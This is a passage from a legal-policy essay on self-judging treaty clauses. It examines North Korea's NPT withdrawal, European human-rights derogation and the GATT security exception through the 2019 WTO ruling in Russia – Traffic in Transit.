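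Russia, Britain and the United States are the treaty's depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. In a statement sent to the Conference on Disarmament, they questioned whether North Korea's reasons for withdrawing were "extraordinary events relating to the subject matter of the Treaty" (Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar, 1993, *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General*). They pointed out that North Korea, as a party without nuclear weapons, had received security assurances from them.

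Their doubt is only partly convincing. A feared nuclear attack is surely related to a treaty on nuclear weapons, and although Team Spirit had taken place nearly every year since 1976, the United States had cancelled it in 1992 and then resumed it. The inspection demand was a much weaker reason. Every party without nuclear weapons agrees to inspections, and if a state could cite an attempt to enforce that duty as a reason to leave, it could avoid inspection by withdrawing. The three governments urged North Korea to retract its notice but did not declare it invalid.

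In Resolution 825, adopted on 11 May by thirteen votes to none with China and Pakistan abstaining, the Security Council likewise called on North Korea to reconsider and to comply with its safeguards agreement. It imposed no sanctions and did not rule on North Korea's reasons for withdrawing.

American and North Korean diplomats then negotiated in New York almost until the notice ran out. According to *VOA Note #13* (2008), an account of the last two days, the Americans expected to finish the wording quickly on 10 June, but the North Korean negotiator, Kang Sok-ju, soon disappointed them. In a joint statement the next day, the two governments agreed on the principle of assurances against the threat and use of force, including nuclear weapons. According to the text in PA-X, a database of peace agreements, North Korea also unilaterally decided to suspend its withdrawal for "as long as it considers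 necessary".

The compromise contained a self-judging clause of its own. North Korea had suspended its withdrawal without cancelling its notice, and it alone would decide how long the suspension lasted. It soon claimed that the suspension gave it privileges, describing itself in a paper circulated by the United Nations (1994) as having a "unique status" under the treaty. The IAEA's head later called this claim legally untenable.

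### 2003: the claim that one day remained

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons material. The arrangement broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal from the treaty.

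KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003) gives North Korea's reasons for withdrawing. President Bush's administration had put the country in an "axis of evil" and, North Korea alleged, made it a target for pre-emptive nuclear attack. The IAEA had passed two hostile resolutions in six weeks. North Korea also said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons".

*No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 2003) reports North Korea's argument that its withdrawal took effect on 11 January because it had already served all but one day of the three months' notice in 1993. The argument has some basis. Article X does not require the three months to be consecutive, and the United States had joined a statement that let North Korea end the suspension of its withdrawal whenever it liked. The Security Council welcomed that statement in a text reproduced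 by HRNK, an American human rights group.

But a bargain between two governments could not take away the other parties' right to notice. The general law of treaties lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but has no rule for pausing one. Article X also ties the notice to particular events. Nearly everything North Korea complained of in 2003 had happened in the previous year or so, and the other parties had received no notice of these events. The better view is that the announcement of 10 January began a new notice period, which ended on 10 April.

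### Why nobody has settled whether it left

If the only defect in the notice was that it was too short, North Korea has been out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty since April 2003. Governments that consider it still a party have to argue either that a defective notice has no effect or that North Korea's reasons for leaving did not meet the treaty's requirements.

Kirgis doubted that a defective notice would be void. Parties promise in Article X to give three months' notice, but the article does not clearly make notice a condition of leaving. On that reading, a state that leaves early has still withdrawn but owes reparation to anyone harmed by its early departure. The ICJ later took a similar view when France refused a request from Djibouti without giving reasons, holding that the omission did not invalidate the refusal. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of states without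 nuclear weapons that includes Japan, maintains instead that a party must meet every requirement of Article X before it can leave, including a "concrete and explicit explanation" of the events.

Drafters can avoid this argument. Under the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, withdrawal "shall only take effect six months after" the depositary receives the notice, and a state that is fighting a war when those six months end remains bound until the war is over. The withdrawing government may still leave for its own reasons, but it cannot shorten the wait. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice under this clause in 2025.

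In practice, North Korea's status remains unsettled because nobody has both the authority and the will to settle it. The Security Council met on 9 April 2003, a day before the three-month notice period ended, and Disarmament Diplomacy reports that China and Russia had blocked even a critical statement. Japan announced the next day that it saw no international consensus that North Korea had withdrawn. An IAEA official told Reuters that only the treaty's members could decide the question, and that they met once every five years. When the members held a preparatory meeting that spring, the chair, László Molnár, kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that they would not have to discuss the country's status.

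Governments probably found it convenient to leave the validity of the withdrawal unsettled. Accepting it would concede that a state can break the safeguards rules and then leave, while rejecting it would mean that the treaty had a member openly building nuclear weapons. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Security Council demanded that it "retract" its announcement of withdrawal and "return" to the treaty, wording that is compatible with either position.

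Whether North Korea remains a party to the NPT still has legal consequences. If it is still a party, each of its six nuclear tests is evidence of a continuing breach, and it is still bound by its safeguards agreement, which lasts as long as its membership. The question matters less than it did, because the same 2006 resolution separately ordered North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons and to act in accordance with the NPT's obligations. That order binds North Korea as a UN member, whatever its status under the treaty.

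The parties did not resolve the status of the withdrawal at their review conference in New York in spring 2026. According to Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, other parties do not recognise it as valid under Article X, and United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) counts 191 parties to the treaty, including North Korea. Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea wanted the final document to call on North Korea to abandon its weapons, but Russia objected that "this issue is closed". The passage was then removed from the draft, according to Sethi and Samudra's *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (2026). North Korea's UN ambassador, quoted by Asia Business Daily, called the withdrawal "a legitimate process". The conference ended on 22 May, the third in a row to end without agreement on any document. The next is due in 2031.

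### Derogation in Europe, where notice can lead to a judgment

A government that derogates from the European Convention on Human Rights must also give notice of its measures and its reasons, in this case to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. Article 15 lets it suspend rights only in a war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and only as far as the emergency strictly requires. It can never suspend some rights, including the right not to be tortured. A person who loses a right under Article 15 can take the government to the European Court of Human Rights.

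*A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009) shows how that court divides the work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament let the Home Secretary detain without trial foreigners suspected of terrorism whom the government could not deport, typically because they might face torture at home. Britain gave notice that it was derogating from the right to liberty, citing a terrorist threat, particularly from foreign nationals. Eleven detainees complained to the court.

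They argued that there was no emergency, since no other European government had derogated over the same threat. The court disagreed, reasoning that each government has to judge the danger to its own country on the facts it knows and need not wait for an attack before acting. The judges gave weight to the views of the Home Secretary, Parliament and the British courts, and noted that the London bombings of July 2005 had shown that the danger was real.

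The court examined the detentions much more closely because they took away people's liberty for years. Some of the suspected terrorists were British citizens, but the law allowed detention only of foreigners. If the government could manage the threat from citizens with milder measures, it was hard to see why it strictly needed to detain foreigners. The court unanimously held that the measures were disproportionate and discriminated unjustifiably against foreigners, as Britain's highest court had held in 2004. It found that the detention of nine of the eleven had breached their right to liberty.

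A court can scrutinize a government's response to a threat more closely than its assessment of the threat. Judges are badly placed to predict a terrorist attack, but they can compare a measure with the government's stated reason for it. A court could have accepted North Korea's fear of an American attack and still asked why that fear justified giving one day's notice.

Even a court cannot force a government to stay in a treaty. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did, rejected the Greek military government's claim of an emergency. Greece left the Council of Europe and gave notice that it was withdrawing from the European Convention on Human Rights. Under the Convention, a departing state is still answerable for what it did while it was bound.

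### What notice can do by itself

A notice period gives governments time to negotiate, but they may not want to. North Korea's three-month notice period in 1993 gave diplomats a deadline, and the talks it prompted led to a freeze on the country's plutonium production that lasted about eight years. The three months from January 2003 led to nothing similar. North Korea would discuss its weapons only with the United States, which insisted on including other countries.

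An opponent can also use the notice period to impose sanctions or attack. Iranian politicians have had reason to consider this, since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's safeguarded nuclear sites in 2025 and again in 2026. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an Iranian member of parliament proposed an urgent bill to leave the NPT, arguing that membership now brought only harm. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on the parliament's national security committee, replied that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal and that merely announcing it could bring Iran further harm. He thought Iran should leave only if it already had a nuclear weapon.

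The notice period discourages a state from leaving the treaty on impulse, because the state is vulnerable while it waits. But that vulnerability also gives a government that has decided to build a weapon a reason to break the treaty secretly first and give notice afterwards.

By late November, Iran had still not decided whether to leave the treaty. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reported that a senior lawmaker supported leaving. RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) quoted the head of a parliamentary committee as saying that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited a decision by the country's leadership.

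If Iran gives notice, its reasons will be harder to dismiss than North Korea's. The bombing of inspected nuclear sites is plainly both extraordinary and related to the treaty. Other governments could reply that the IAEA's board had already found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, but Article X does not expressly bar a state in breach from withdrawing.

A written statement of reasons would at least give other states something to judge Iran's later conduct against. In 2003 North Korea said that it did not intend to make nuclear weapons, and in February 2005 it announced that it had made some. The reversal was obvious from its own statement but had no legal consequence under Article X.

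The Security Council is the closest thing to a forum for withdrawals under Article X. In Resolution 1887 (2009) it promised to take up any notice of withdrawal without delay, including the events the state cites, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches committed before it leaves. The Council can impose sanctions if it finds a threat to peace, but it is a political body and five of its members have a veto. If Iran gave notice, it would be asking the Council to consider the bombing of its nuclear sites, in which the United States, one of the five, took part.

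## How governments used GATT Article XXI: restraint from 1947 and its decline after 2017

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the GATT gave governments a forum to challenge another member's security claim. They seldom pursued a challenge to its conclusion, and no panel ruled on the meaning of Article XXI until 2019. For most of that time, few governments relied openly on the article, usually in response to a war or a serious political crisis. After 2017, governments led by the United States began to defend large restrictions on ordinary goods as security measures, and formal complaints multiplied.

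### What the drafters wanted in 1947

Article XXI came from negotiations over an International Trade Organization, which was never established. The GATT took over much of the organization's draft charter. The first American draft of that charter, from September 1946, put security in the same list of exceptions as public health and allowed appeals to the ICJ on legal questions about security.

By July 1947 the American delegation was divided. A War Department representative wanted each member to decide for itself whether a measure was necessary and whether it related to a listed subject, such as arms. Others feared that some countries would abuse such a broad clause, and one delegate thought it would be better to give up the charter altogether. The WTO panel report *Russia* (2019) draws on archival research by the legal scholar Kenneth Vandevelde, who found that the delegation voted for the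 narrower wording.

The United States now gives a different account. *United States* (2021), a brief by the US Trade Representative (USTR) in a later dispute, argues that the delegation rejected the War Department's wording only because the existing text already gave members enough freedom. The brief quotes a memorandum by the delegation's legal adviser, Seymour Rubin, who wrote that nobody could challenge a measure in one of the listed fields, however remote its connection with the problem. But Rubin said this applied only "if the measure falls in any of these fields", which leaves room for someone else to ask whether it does. The brief makes a better point when it objects that one delegation's private papers cannot show what all the parties agreed.

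During the negotiations on 24 July 1947, the Dutch delegate asked what "essential security interests" and "emergency in international relations" meant, fearing a large loophole. With some peace treaties still unsigned, the delegate argued, a government might claim an emergency and protect its farmers to secure its food supply. The American delegate replied that the clause had to balance leaving "some latitude" for real security needs against admitting "measures which really have a commercial purpose". The American example of an emergency was the period before the United States entered the war in 1941, when it had already put its trade under strict control. The chairman added that the atmosphere inside the new organisation would be the only effective guarantee against abuse.

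Australia asked whether members could still bring complaints about security measures. The American delegate answered that they could, but that a measure within the exception would not violate the charter. A country harmed by such a measure might still seek some redress through what trade lawyers call a non-violation complaint, a claim over lost trade benefits that does not require proof of a breach. The delegate's answer did not settle who would decide whether a measure was within the exception.

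### Czechoslovakia, Ghana and Sweden

Article XXI was first tested in 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about US export controls. In 1948 the United States had begun to require licences for exports of scarce or militarily significant goods to eastern Europe, while granting them for countries in the Marshall Plan. Czechoslovakia objected that the United States was restricting anything that might add to "military potential", a much looser concept than supplying a "military establishment", the wording in Article XXI. The United States refused to name the goods it considered most strategic because it thought naming them would harm its security.

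In June 1949 the GATT's members rejected Czechoslovakia's complaint about US export controls by seventeen votes to one, with three abstentions. Britain argued that every country must be the judge "in the last resort" of its own security, but that each should avoid undermining the agreement. The vote is weak evidence of what Article XXI means, since the members gave no joint reasons and most of them sided with the United States in the Cold War. In 1951 the members allowed the United States and Czechoslovakia to suspend their GATT obligations to each other.

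Ghana made a broader claim in 1961, when Portugal was joining the GATT, saying that each member was "the sole judge" of what its security required. Ghana was boycotting Portuguese goods over Portugal's war in Angola, which it regarded as a threat to peace in Africa. Nobody contradicted Ghana, the chairman took note of its statement, and Portugal joined the following year.

USTR reads too much into that silence when it treats it as agreement that the article is self-judging. The other governments could admit Portugal without arguing with Ghana, and they may have sympathised with the boycott while disliking the reasoning. The WTO panel left the episode out of its survey of practice, reasoning that statements made during accession talks cannot establish a common practice among the parties.

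Sweden's 1975 import quotas on leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots came much closer to what the Dutch delegate had feared. Sweden's footwear industry had been shrinking since the 1960s, which the government attributed partly to high production costs. It argued that it needed to keep enough factories to supply the population in a war, and that the quotas therefore followed "the spirit of Article XXI". Several governments doubted this and complained that Sweden had offered no detailed economic justification. Sweden agreed to consult them, and ended the quotas on leather and plastic shoes in July 1977.

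The Swedish case shows how hard it is to separate security motives from protectionist ones. A neutral country may well need to be able to make boots during a war, but it can usually keep stocks or subsidise a few factories instead of restricting imports. Import quotas also help an industry that is losing customers to cheaper foreign shoes.

### The Falklands sanctions and the decision of 1982

After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the European Community, Canada and Australia suspended imports from Argentina. Argentina objected that most of these countries were not party to the conflict and faced no threat to their security. Spain thought that Article XXI could justify Britain's measures but doubted that it covered those of the other countries. The Community answered that it was exercising an inherent right that required "neither notification, justification nor approval".

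The sanctions ended soon after the fighting did, but Argentina wanted a formal interpretation of Article XXI. It asked, among other things, whether a country outside a conflict could decide for itself that there was an emergency. The members could not agree on an answer. On 30 November 1982 they adopted a decision on procedure instead, to apply until they made a formal interpretation, which they never did. It provided that:

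- a member using Article XXI should tell the others about its trade measures "to the fullest extent possible", and
- members affected by such measures kept their full rights under the GATT.

The decision also asked governments to consider the interests of third parties. Its preamble refers to members' rights "when they consider" that security is involved, and USTR concludes from this that the members accepted the article as self-judging. But the preamble only repeats the article's own verb, and a member that kept its full rights presumably kept the right to complain. It seems both sides could sign the text without conceding anything. The notification rule was weak because it set no deadline and did not require a government to give reasons.

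### The embargo on Nicaragua and the barred question

The United States cut Nicaragua's sugar quota in 1983. President Reagan linked the cut to Nicaragua's military build-up, but the United States did not rely on Article XXI. It told a GATT panel that it was not invoking any exception or defending the cut "in GATT terms". The panel found a breach in 1984. The United States let the members adopt the report but kept the cut in place, insisting that the wider dispute had to be resolved first.

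A year later the United States did invoke the article for its full embargo on Nicaragua. Nicaragua said it was absurd to suggest that such a small country could threaten the United States. India argued that a government had to show a "genuine nexus" between its security and the trade measure. The European Community accepted that each member judged its own security needs, but added that members could not use this discretion arbitrarily.

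A complaint then needed consensus to reach a panel, so the United States could set conditions. In October 1985 it agreed to a panel on the condition that the panel not examine "the validity of or motivation for" its use of Article XXI. The panel therefore concluded in 1986 that it could not find the United States either in compliance with the GATT or in breach of it. It also declined to rule on a non-violation complaint. Even if that complaint had succeeded, the United States would not have had to lift the embargo, and Nicaragua had no trade with the United States left to restrict in retaliation.

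Nicaragua blocked adoption of the report, arguing that accepting it would deny Nicaragua a real examination of its complaint. The United States lifted the embargo in March 1990, soon after the Sandinistas lost an election, saying that the conditions that had made it necessary no longer existed. Cuba replied that this proved the embargo's purpose had been political.

### Helms-Burton

By 1996 a defendant could no longer block a panel. Since 1989 a complaining government had been entitled to a panel the second time it asked at a meeting, unless the members decided otherwise, and the new WTO strengthened this right.

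The European Community brought a WTO case against the Helms-Burton Act, which the United States passed after Cuba shot down two American civilian aircraft. The Act let Americans whose property Cuba had confiscated sue foreign companies that used it, and barred those companies' executives from the United States. The Community objected to the application of American policy on Cuba to European companies, not to the policy itself. The United States replied that the WTO existed to manage trade relations, not diplomatic or security matters, and warned that the case could damage the young organisation.

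The WTO established a panel in November 1996. The Community suspended the case the next year and reached an understanding in which the US government agreed to consult Congress about a waiver for Europeans. The panel's authority lapsed in April 1998. Both sides probably had good reasons to settle. A ruling for the United States would have encouraged other governments to use the exception, while a ruling against it might have led Congress to defy the WTO.

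### Why governments seldom relied on the exception

*The National Security Exception at the WTO* (Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, 2024) describes the security exceptions as "practically in hibernation" until recently. One explanation is that governments shared a norm of restraint. The WTO panel observed that most uses of the emergency clause concerned armed conflict or acute crisis, and that members had generally tried to keep such matters separate from commercial disputes, though it gave this no legal weight. Governments also talked as if there were a norm. In the debates over Nicaragua, Sweden called for "utmost prudence", and Hungary thought the most powerful trading nations should show the most self-restraint.

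Governments were less consistent in practice. Austria restricted penicillin imports from at least 1970 to 1990 to keep a local supply for emergencies, although other countries managed without such restrictions. The United States defended its oil import quotas under Article XXI in 1970, but the European Community suspected that the quotas mainly helped American oil companies. These measures attracted little attention because governments discussed them in technical committees. The norm of restraint seems to have discouraged conspicuous security claims more than it discouraged protectionism.

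The best direct evidence supports another explanation, that governments feared others would copy them. In 1951 the US Congress restricted dairy imports, calling this necessary for the country's "essential security interests" during the Korean War. Canada saw little connection between cheese and national security. An American agriculture official warned the Senate that using the exception to protect a few products would give other countries "a good excuse" to shut out American farm goods. At the GATT, the US government admitted that the restrictions were unlawful, and the members let the Netherlands limit imports of American wheat flour every year until 1959.

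Governments had reason to fear that if they invoked Article XXI, others would do the same. In 1999 Nicaragua taxed all goods from Honduras and Colombia in response to a maritime boundary treaty between the two countries. When Colombia asked for a panel, Nicaragua answered that a government should be "the sole judge" of its essential security interests, much the same argument the United States had earlier made against Nicaragua. Under the ICJ's reciprocity rule, a state could use its opponent's self-judging reservation against that opponent in the same case. GATT had no such rule, but any member could later invoke the same article against any other.

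Fear of copying explains the low count less well for political sanctions, which governments imposed quite often. The count here owes more to sanctions that never came before a panel. The United States told the GATT in 1986 that there had been many instances of trade sanctions for apparent security reasons and that members had rarely raised them. Its own embargo on Cuba began in 1962, and no panel ever considered it as a whole. Governments also needed no exception to restrict trade with some of the West's main rivals while those countries were outside the system, because they owed them no GATT obligations. The Soviet Union never joined the GATT, China entered the WTO only in 2001, and Russia entered in 2012.

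Governments therefore did show restraint, but less than the short list of disputes suggests. They showed the most when they wanted to protect an industry but risked losing exports of their own.

### Steel, Qatar and chemicals for computer chips

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar and closed their borders or ports to it, accusing it of supporting terrorism. Qatar filed WTO complaints against the first three. The measures resembled the older political sanctions, but Qatar pursued its case against Saudi Arabia until a panel issued a report, which the two governments later agreed not to adopt. The four countries restored relations with Qatar in January 2021.

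The American tariffs of March 2018 broke more clearly with earlier restraint. President Trump imposed duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium under Section 232 of a 1962 law, which allows restrictions on imports that threaten national security. Japan had complained in 1969 that this law did not define "security". The Commerce Department argued that imports were weakening industries the country would need in a war. But Defense Secretary James Mattis noted that the armed forces needed only about 3 per cent of American output of each metal, and he worried about the effect on allies.

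The tariffs soon covered metal from Canada, Mexico and the European Union. Nine WTO members filed complaints, and several retaliated immediately, treating the tariffs as ordinary protection for an industry. Panels rejected the American defence in 2022 in the cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions*.

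In July 2019 Japan tightened its licensing of exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make computer chips and display screens, citing security and problems with South Korea's export controls. South Korea regarded the move as retaliation for court rulings that had ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers. It took the case to the WTO but withdrew it before any ruling, in March 2023, when Japan agreed to lift the restrictions. Some of the chemicals have military uses, so a licence requirement could have served a security purpose, but the timing made Japan's explanation hard to believe.

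### How large the increase was

The size of the increase depends on what one counts. The WTO panel's appendix lists seventeen sets of measures between January 1948 and June 2017, or about one every four years. It leaves out accession talks and notifications that nobody debated, but includes a few measures for which the government did not formally invoke Article XXI. Five of these disputes led to a panel. Only two of the panels issued reports, and neither examined whether the exception applied.

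From July 2017 to the end of 2020, members filed at least fifteen formal complaints about measures that the other government attributed to security. Nine concerned the metal tariffs and four came from Qatar. South Korea filed another, and Hong Kong complained about an American rule that its goods be labelled as made in China. The fifteen complaints concerned only four sets of measures, but that is still more than one set a year. Comparing this rate with the appendix's count understates the change, because the appendix also includes matters that governments raised only in committees.

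*Soaring Abuse of "National Security" Exceptions Has Wrecked the Multilateral Trading System* (Steil and Harding, 2024) counts the notices of proposed technical regulations that cite national security. There were a record 95 in 2024. Lower- and lower-middle-income countries filed 66 of these, after filing almost none in 2019. The United States had filed 30 since 2017. Before 2017, most such notices covered goods like armaments and signal-jamming equipment, but recent ones include cocoa beans, animal feed and doorframes.

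Steil and Harding blame American abuse of the exception and the American refusal to let the WTO fill vacancies on its appeal body. The timing is consistent with their explanation, and in 1951 the agriculture official had predicted the spread to poorer countries. But a notice of this kind is not an Article XXI defence. The WTO's agreement on technical regulations lists national security among the legitimate aims of a regulation, and a government can cite several aims in one notice. The figures therefore show that governments have become readier to mention security, but not how many trade barriers depend on it.

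Security claims have risen while trade restrictions in general have increased. The WTO (2026) recorded 333 new restrictive measures of all kinds in the first half of 2026, against 300 in the whole of 2025. Its Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, again asked members for restraint.

### Whether the threats changed

Some of the increase may reflect real changes in what threatens a country. The United States traded little with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, but China is now both its military rival and a central supplier. Chips designed for commercial data centres can also serve an army. Governments worry that a rival could cut off medicines or minerals, or gain access to a power grid through imported equipment. In 2023 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, defended strict export controls on a small number of advanced technologies as a "small yard and high fence".

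This view is persuasive for advanced chips, and it exposes a gap in Article XXI, whose 1947 list does not mention dependence on a rival in peacetime. A government sincerely worried about such dependence has to interpret one of the listed items broadly. The worry is not entirely new, since Sweden and Austria made similar arguments about boots and penicillin. The Cato Institute's *Black Hole National Security* warns that the exceptions will become the rules if such claims become normal.

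The tariffs of April 2025 are much harder to explain by changed threats. President Trump declared a national emergency over America's "large and persistent" trade deficits in goods and imposed a tariff of at least 10 per cent on imports from nearly every country. He argued in the order that the deficits had hollowed out American manufacturing and left the defence industry dependent on foreign adversaries. When Brazil complained to the WTO that August, the United States replied that the WTO could not review questions of national security.

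A country that can no longer build enough ships or ammunition has a security problem. But the higher "reciprocal" rates came from a formula based on the size of each country's trade surplus with the United States, regardless of what it sold or whether it was an ally. Countries that bought more from the United States than they sold to it still faced the 10 per cent tariff. The order exempted semiconductors and some critical minerals, where the security argument was strongest, although the government was considering separate tariffs on some of these goods.

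A deficit that had lasted for decades is also hard to describe as an "emergency in international relations". The GATT has a separate article for countries whose foreign reserves are running low, which requires them to consult the other members. If a trade deficit qualified under Article XXI, a government could avoid this consultation by describing an economic problem as a security problem.

The US Supreme Court held in February 2026 that the emergency-powers law Trump had used to impose tariffs did not authorise them. The court was interpreting an American statute, so it did not decide whether the GATT's security exception could have covered the tariffs.

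## The 2019 WTO panel in Russia – Traffic in Transit

The panel in Russia – Traffic in Transit was the first to rule on the meaning of Article XXI. Russia had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods by road and rail across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and it gave the panel hardly any explanation. In April 2019 the panel rejected Russia's argument that Russia alone could decide whether the security exception applied, but it held that the exception did apply and ruled against Ukraine.

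### What Russia restricted

Relations between Russia and Ukraine collapsed after a change of government in Kyiv in February 2014. In March Russia annexed Crimea. Ukraine had decided not to join the Eurasian Economic Union, Russia's customs union with several of its neighbours, and that same month it signed the political part of an association agreement with the European Union. Other countries imposed sanctions on Russia, which responded in August by banning many of their food products.

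The WTO panel examined three sets of measures:

- **November 2014.** Russia stopped plant and animal products under its food ban from crossing its territory by way of Belarus. Such goods could reach Kazakhstan and other countries only through designated checkpoints on Russia's own border.
- **January 2016.** Lorries and trains from Ukraine to Kazakhstan could no longer cross directly into Russia. They had to go round through Belarus, with seals and registration cards that officials checked on entry and exit. Russia extended the rule to traffic for Kyrgyzstan in July.
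- **July 2016.** Russia banned transit to both countries for any product on which the Eurasian Economic Union charged import duty, and for food on the banned list. Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan could ask for an exemption, but according to Ukraine Russia had never granted one.

On 1 January 2016, the economic part of Ukraine's agreement with the European Union began to apply, Russia suspended its own free-trade arrangement with Ukraine, and the detour through Belarus became compulsory. Russia's prime minister had reportedly maintained that Ukraine could not belong to both free-trade areas, and Russia feared that European goods would enter its market disguised as Ukrainian ones.

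The GATT guarantees freedom of transit, and Russia did not try to show that it had complied. The panel thought that in normal times Ukraine would have had a good initial case against all three sets of measures (paragraph 8.2). The outcome therefore depended on the security exception.

### What the governments asked the panel to do

Russia argued that the panel had no jurisdiction over measures taken under Article XXI and should only record that Russia had invoked the article. The United States, which joined the case as a third party, first wrote that the panel lacked authority to review the defence. It later accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but called the matter non-justiciable, arguing that no legal criteria existed for judging what a government considers essential to its security. If the panel had accepted either argument, it would not have ruled on whether Russia had broken the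 GATT.

Ukraine replied that Article XXI is a defence, which Russia had to prove. It argued that if the article were non-justiciable, the defendant would decide the outcome of the dispute. Most of the other governments that took part also thought that the panel could review the defence, but the WTO's record of their arguments shows how little else they agreed on:

| Government | Could the panel review the defence? | Who decides whether there is an emergency? | Who decides whether the measure is necessary? |
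|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | No, it had no jurisdiction | The member | The member |
| United States | No, the matter was non-justiciable | The member | The member |
| Canada | Yes | The member, if it can substantiate an honest belief | The member, on the same condition |
| Singapore | Yes | The member, in good faith | The member, in good faith |
| Brazil | Yes | Largely the member, but it must produce evidence | The member, if the measure has a plausible link to its stated purpose |
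| European Union | Yes | The panel | The member, if its view is plausible and it acts in good faith |
| Ukraine | Yes | The panel | The member, if it could reasonably reach that view |

Moldova wanted the strictest review, in which the panel would weigh the measure's contribution to security against its effect on trade and look for less harmful alternatives, as panels do under the GATT's general exceptions. Japan accepted that the panel could consider the defence but worried that such cases would overburden the WTO, and urged Russia and Ukraine to settle.

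### Why the panel could judge the emergency

The panel started from the principle that an international tribunal may decide its own jurisdiction (7.53). Lauterpacht had accused France of taking this power from the ICJ with its reservation. The WTO's dispute rules contain no special procedure for Article XXI, so Russia's defence came before the panel like any other argument (7.56). Russia's objection now depended entirely on its reading of the article, so the panel had to interpret the article to answer it.

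The panel admitted that the grammar of paragraph (b) allows the widest reading, on which "which it considers" covers the listed circumstances as well as the chapeau (7.63 and 7.65). It rejected that reading mainly because the list exists to limit the member's discretion, and could not do so if the member also decided whether a listed circumstance existed. It also thought the circumstances were matters of fact. Whether a government acted during a war is a question of dates (7.70), and outsiders can tell whether there is a war (7.71).

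The panel also relied on the purpose of the GATT, which is to make trade more secure and predictable. Under Russia's reading, a member's obligations would depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will of that Member" (7.79). Lauterpacht had made the same point in *Norwegian Loans*, relying on the French Civil Code. The panel found support in the 1947 drafting records and concluded that a panel must judge the listed circumstances objectively (7.101). It distinguished *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms* because the treaties in those cases did not contain the words "it considers".

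The panel's conclusion is sound, but it connected jurisdiction to interpretation in an odd way. It held that it had jurisdiction because the article was not "totally" self-judging (7.102–7.104), which suggests that it would have lacked jurisdiction over a totally self-judging clause. On Schill and Briese's approach, the panel would have had jurisdiction even then, and the breadth of the clause would have determined how much it could review.

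The panel dismissed the American argument briefly, because that argument also depended on the article being totally self-judging (7.103). In a footnote it cited the ICJ's view that a court may answer a legal question whatever its political background. That view is a good answer about the existence of an emergency, for which the panel went on to supply legal criteria, but a weaker one about necessity, on which the panel in the end reviewed nothing.

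### An emergency that Russia barely described

The panel defined an emergency in international relations as open or latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state" (7.76). Almost any serious quarrel between governments could count as heightened tension, so the panel excluded political or economic differences unless they give rise to defence or military interests, or to interests in maintaining law and public order (7.75).

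Russia initially told the panel only that an emergency had occurred in 2014 and had threatened its security. Ukraine complained that it did not know which emergency Russia meant. At the panel's second meeting, Russia asked, as a "hypothetical question", whether there would be an emergency if a neighbouring country suffered unrest near the border and lost control of the border, if refugees crossed over, and if that country and others imposed sanctions that the United Nations had not authorised.

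The panel asked how closely Russia's hypothetical resembled the real situation. Russia's representative answered that Russia had used a hypothetical to avoid disclosing information, and pointed to a paragraph in Ukraine's 2016 trade policy report to the WTO. In that paragraph, Ukraine blamed its poor economic performance partly on the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in its east.

Russia had given a date, named Ukraine, mentioned the border and the sanctions, and pointed out that the events were public knowledge. The panel accepted this as enough to identify the emergency (7.119). To decide whether the events amounted to an emergency, the panel relied on two UN General Assembly resolutions and on other countries' sanctions (7.122–7.123). The first resolution, in March 2014, showed international concern about Ukraine's territory. The second, in December 2016, condemned Russia's occupation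 of Crimea and referred to the Geneva Conventions, which apply in armed conflict. Russia had voted against both resolutions. Ukraine had submitted them as evidence, and so supplied much of the proof for Russia's defence.

Russia introduced all its measures after the emergency began, so it took them "in time of" the emergency (7.124–7.125). The panel held that responsibility for the emergency was irrelevant (7.121). Unlike customary necessity, Article XXI does not exclude a state that contributed to the emergency, and a trade panel had good reason not to rule on who started an armed conflict. But the result is uncomfortable, because a government can invade its neighbour and then rely on the resulting emergency to restrict trade with it.

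### Russia's interests and the plausibility test

After finding that an emergency existed, the panel turned to the chapeau. It described essential security interests as those relating to the "quintessential functions of the state", meaning protecting its territory and people from external threats and maintaining order at home (7.130). Each member generally defines these interests for itself, because they depend on its situation and on how it perceives threats (7.131). But it must do so in good faith (7.132), and it may not escape its GATT obligations by relabelling an ordinary trade interest as a security interest (7.133).

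A member must also articulate its security interests well enough to show that they are genuine (7.134). The further the emergency is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the more specific the member must be (7.135), because its interests may be less obvious in a diplomatic crisis than in a war on its border.

Russia never explicitly stated which interests it was protecting, but it did refer to the security of its border with Ukraine. Because the emergency was very close to the "hard core" of war, the panel found this "minimally satisfactory", despite what it called Russia's "allusiveness" (7.136–7.137).

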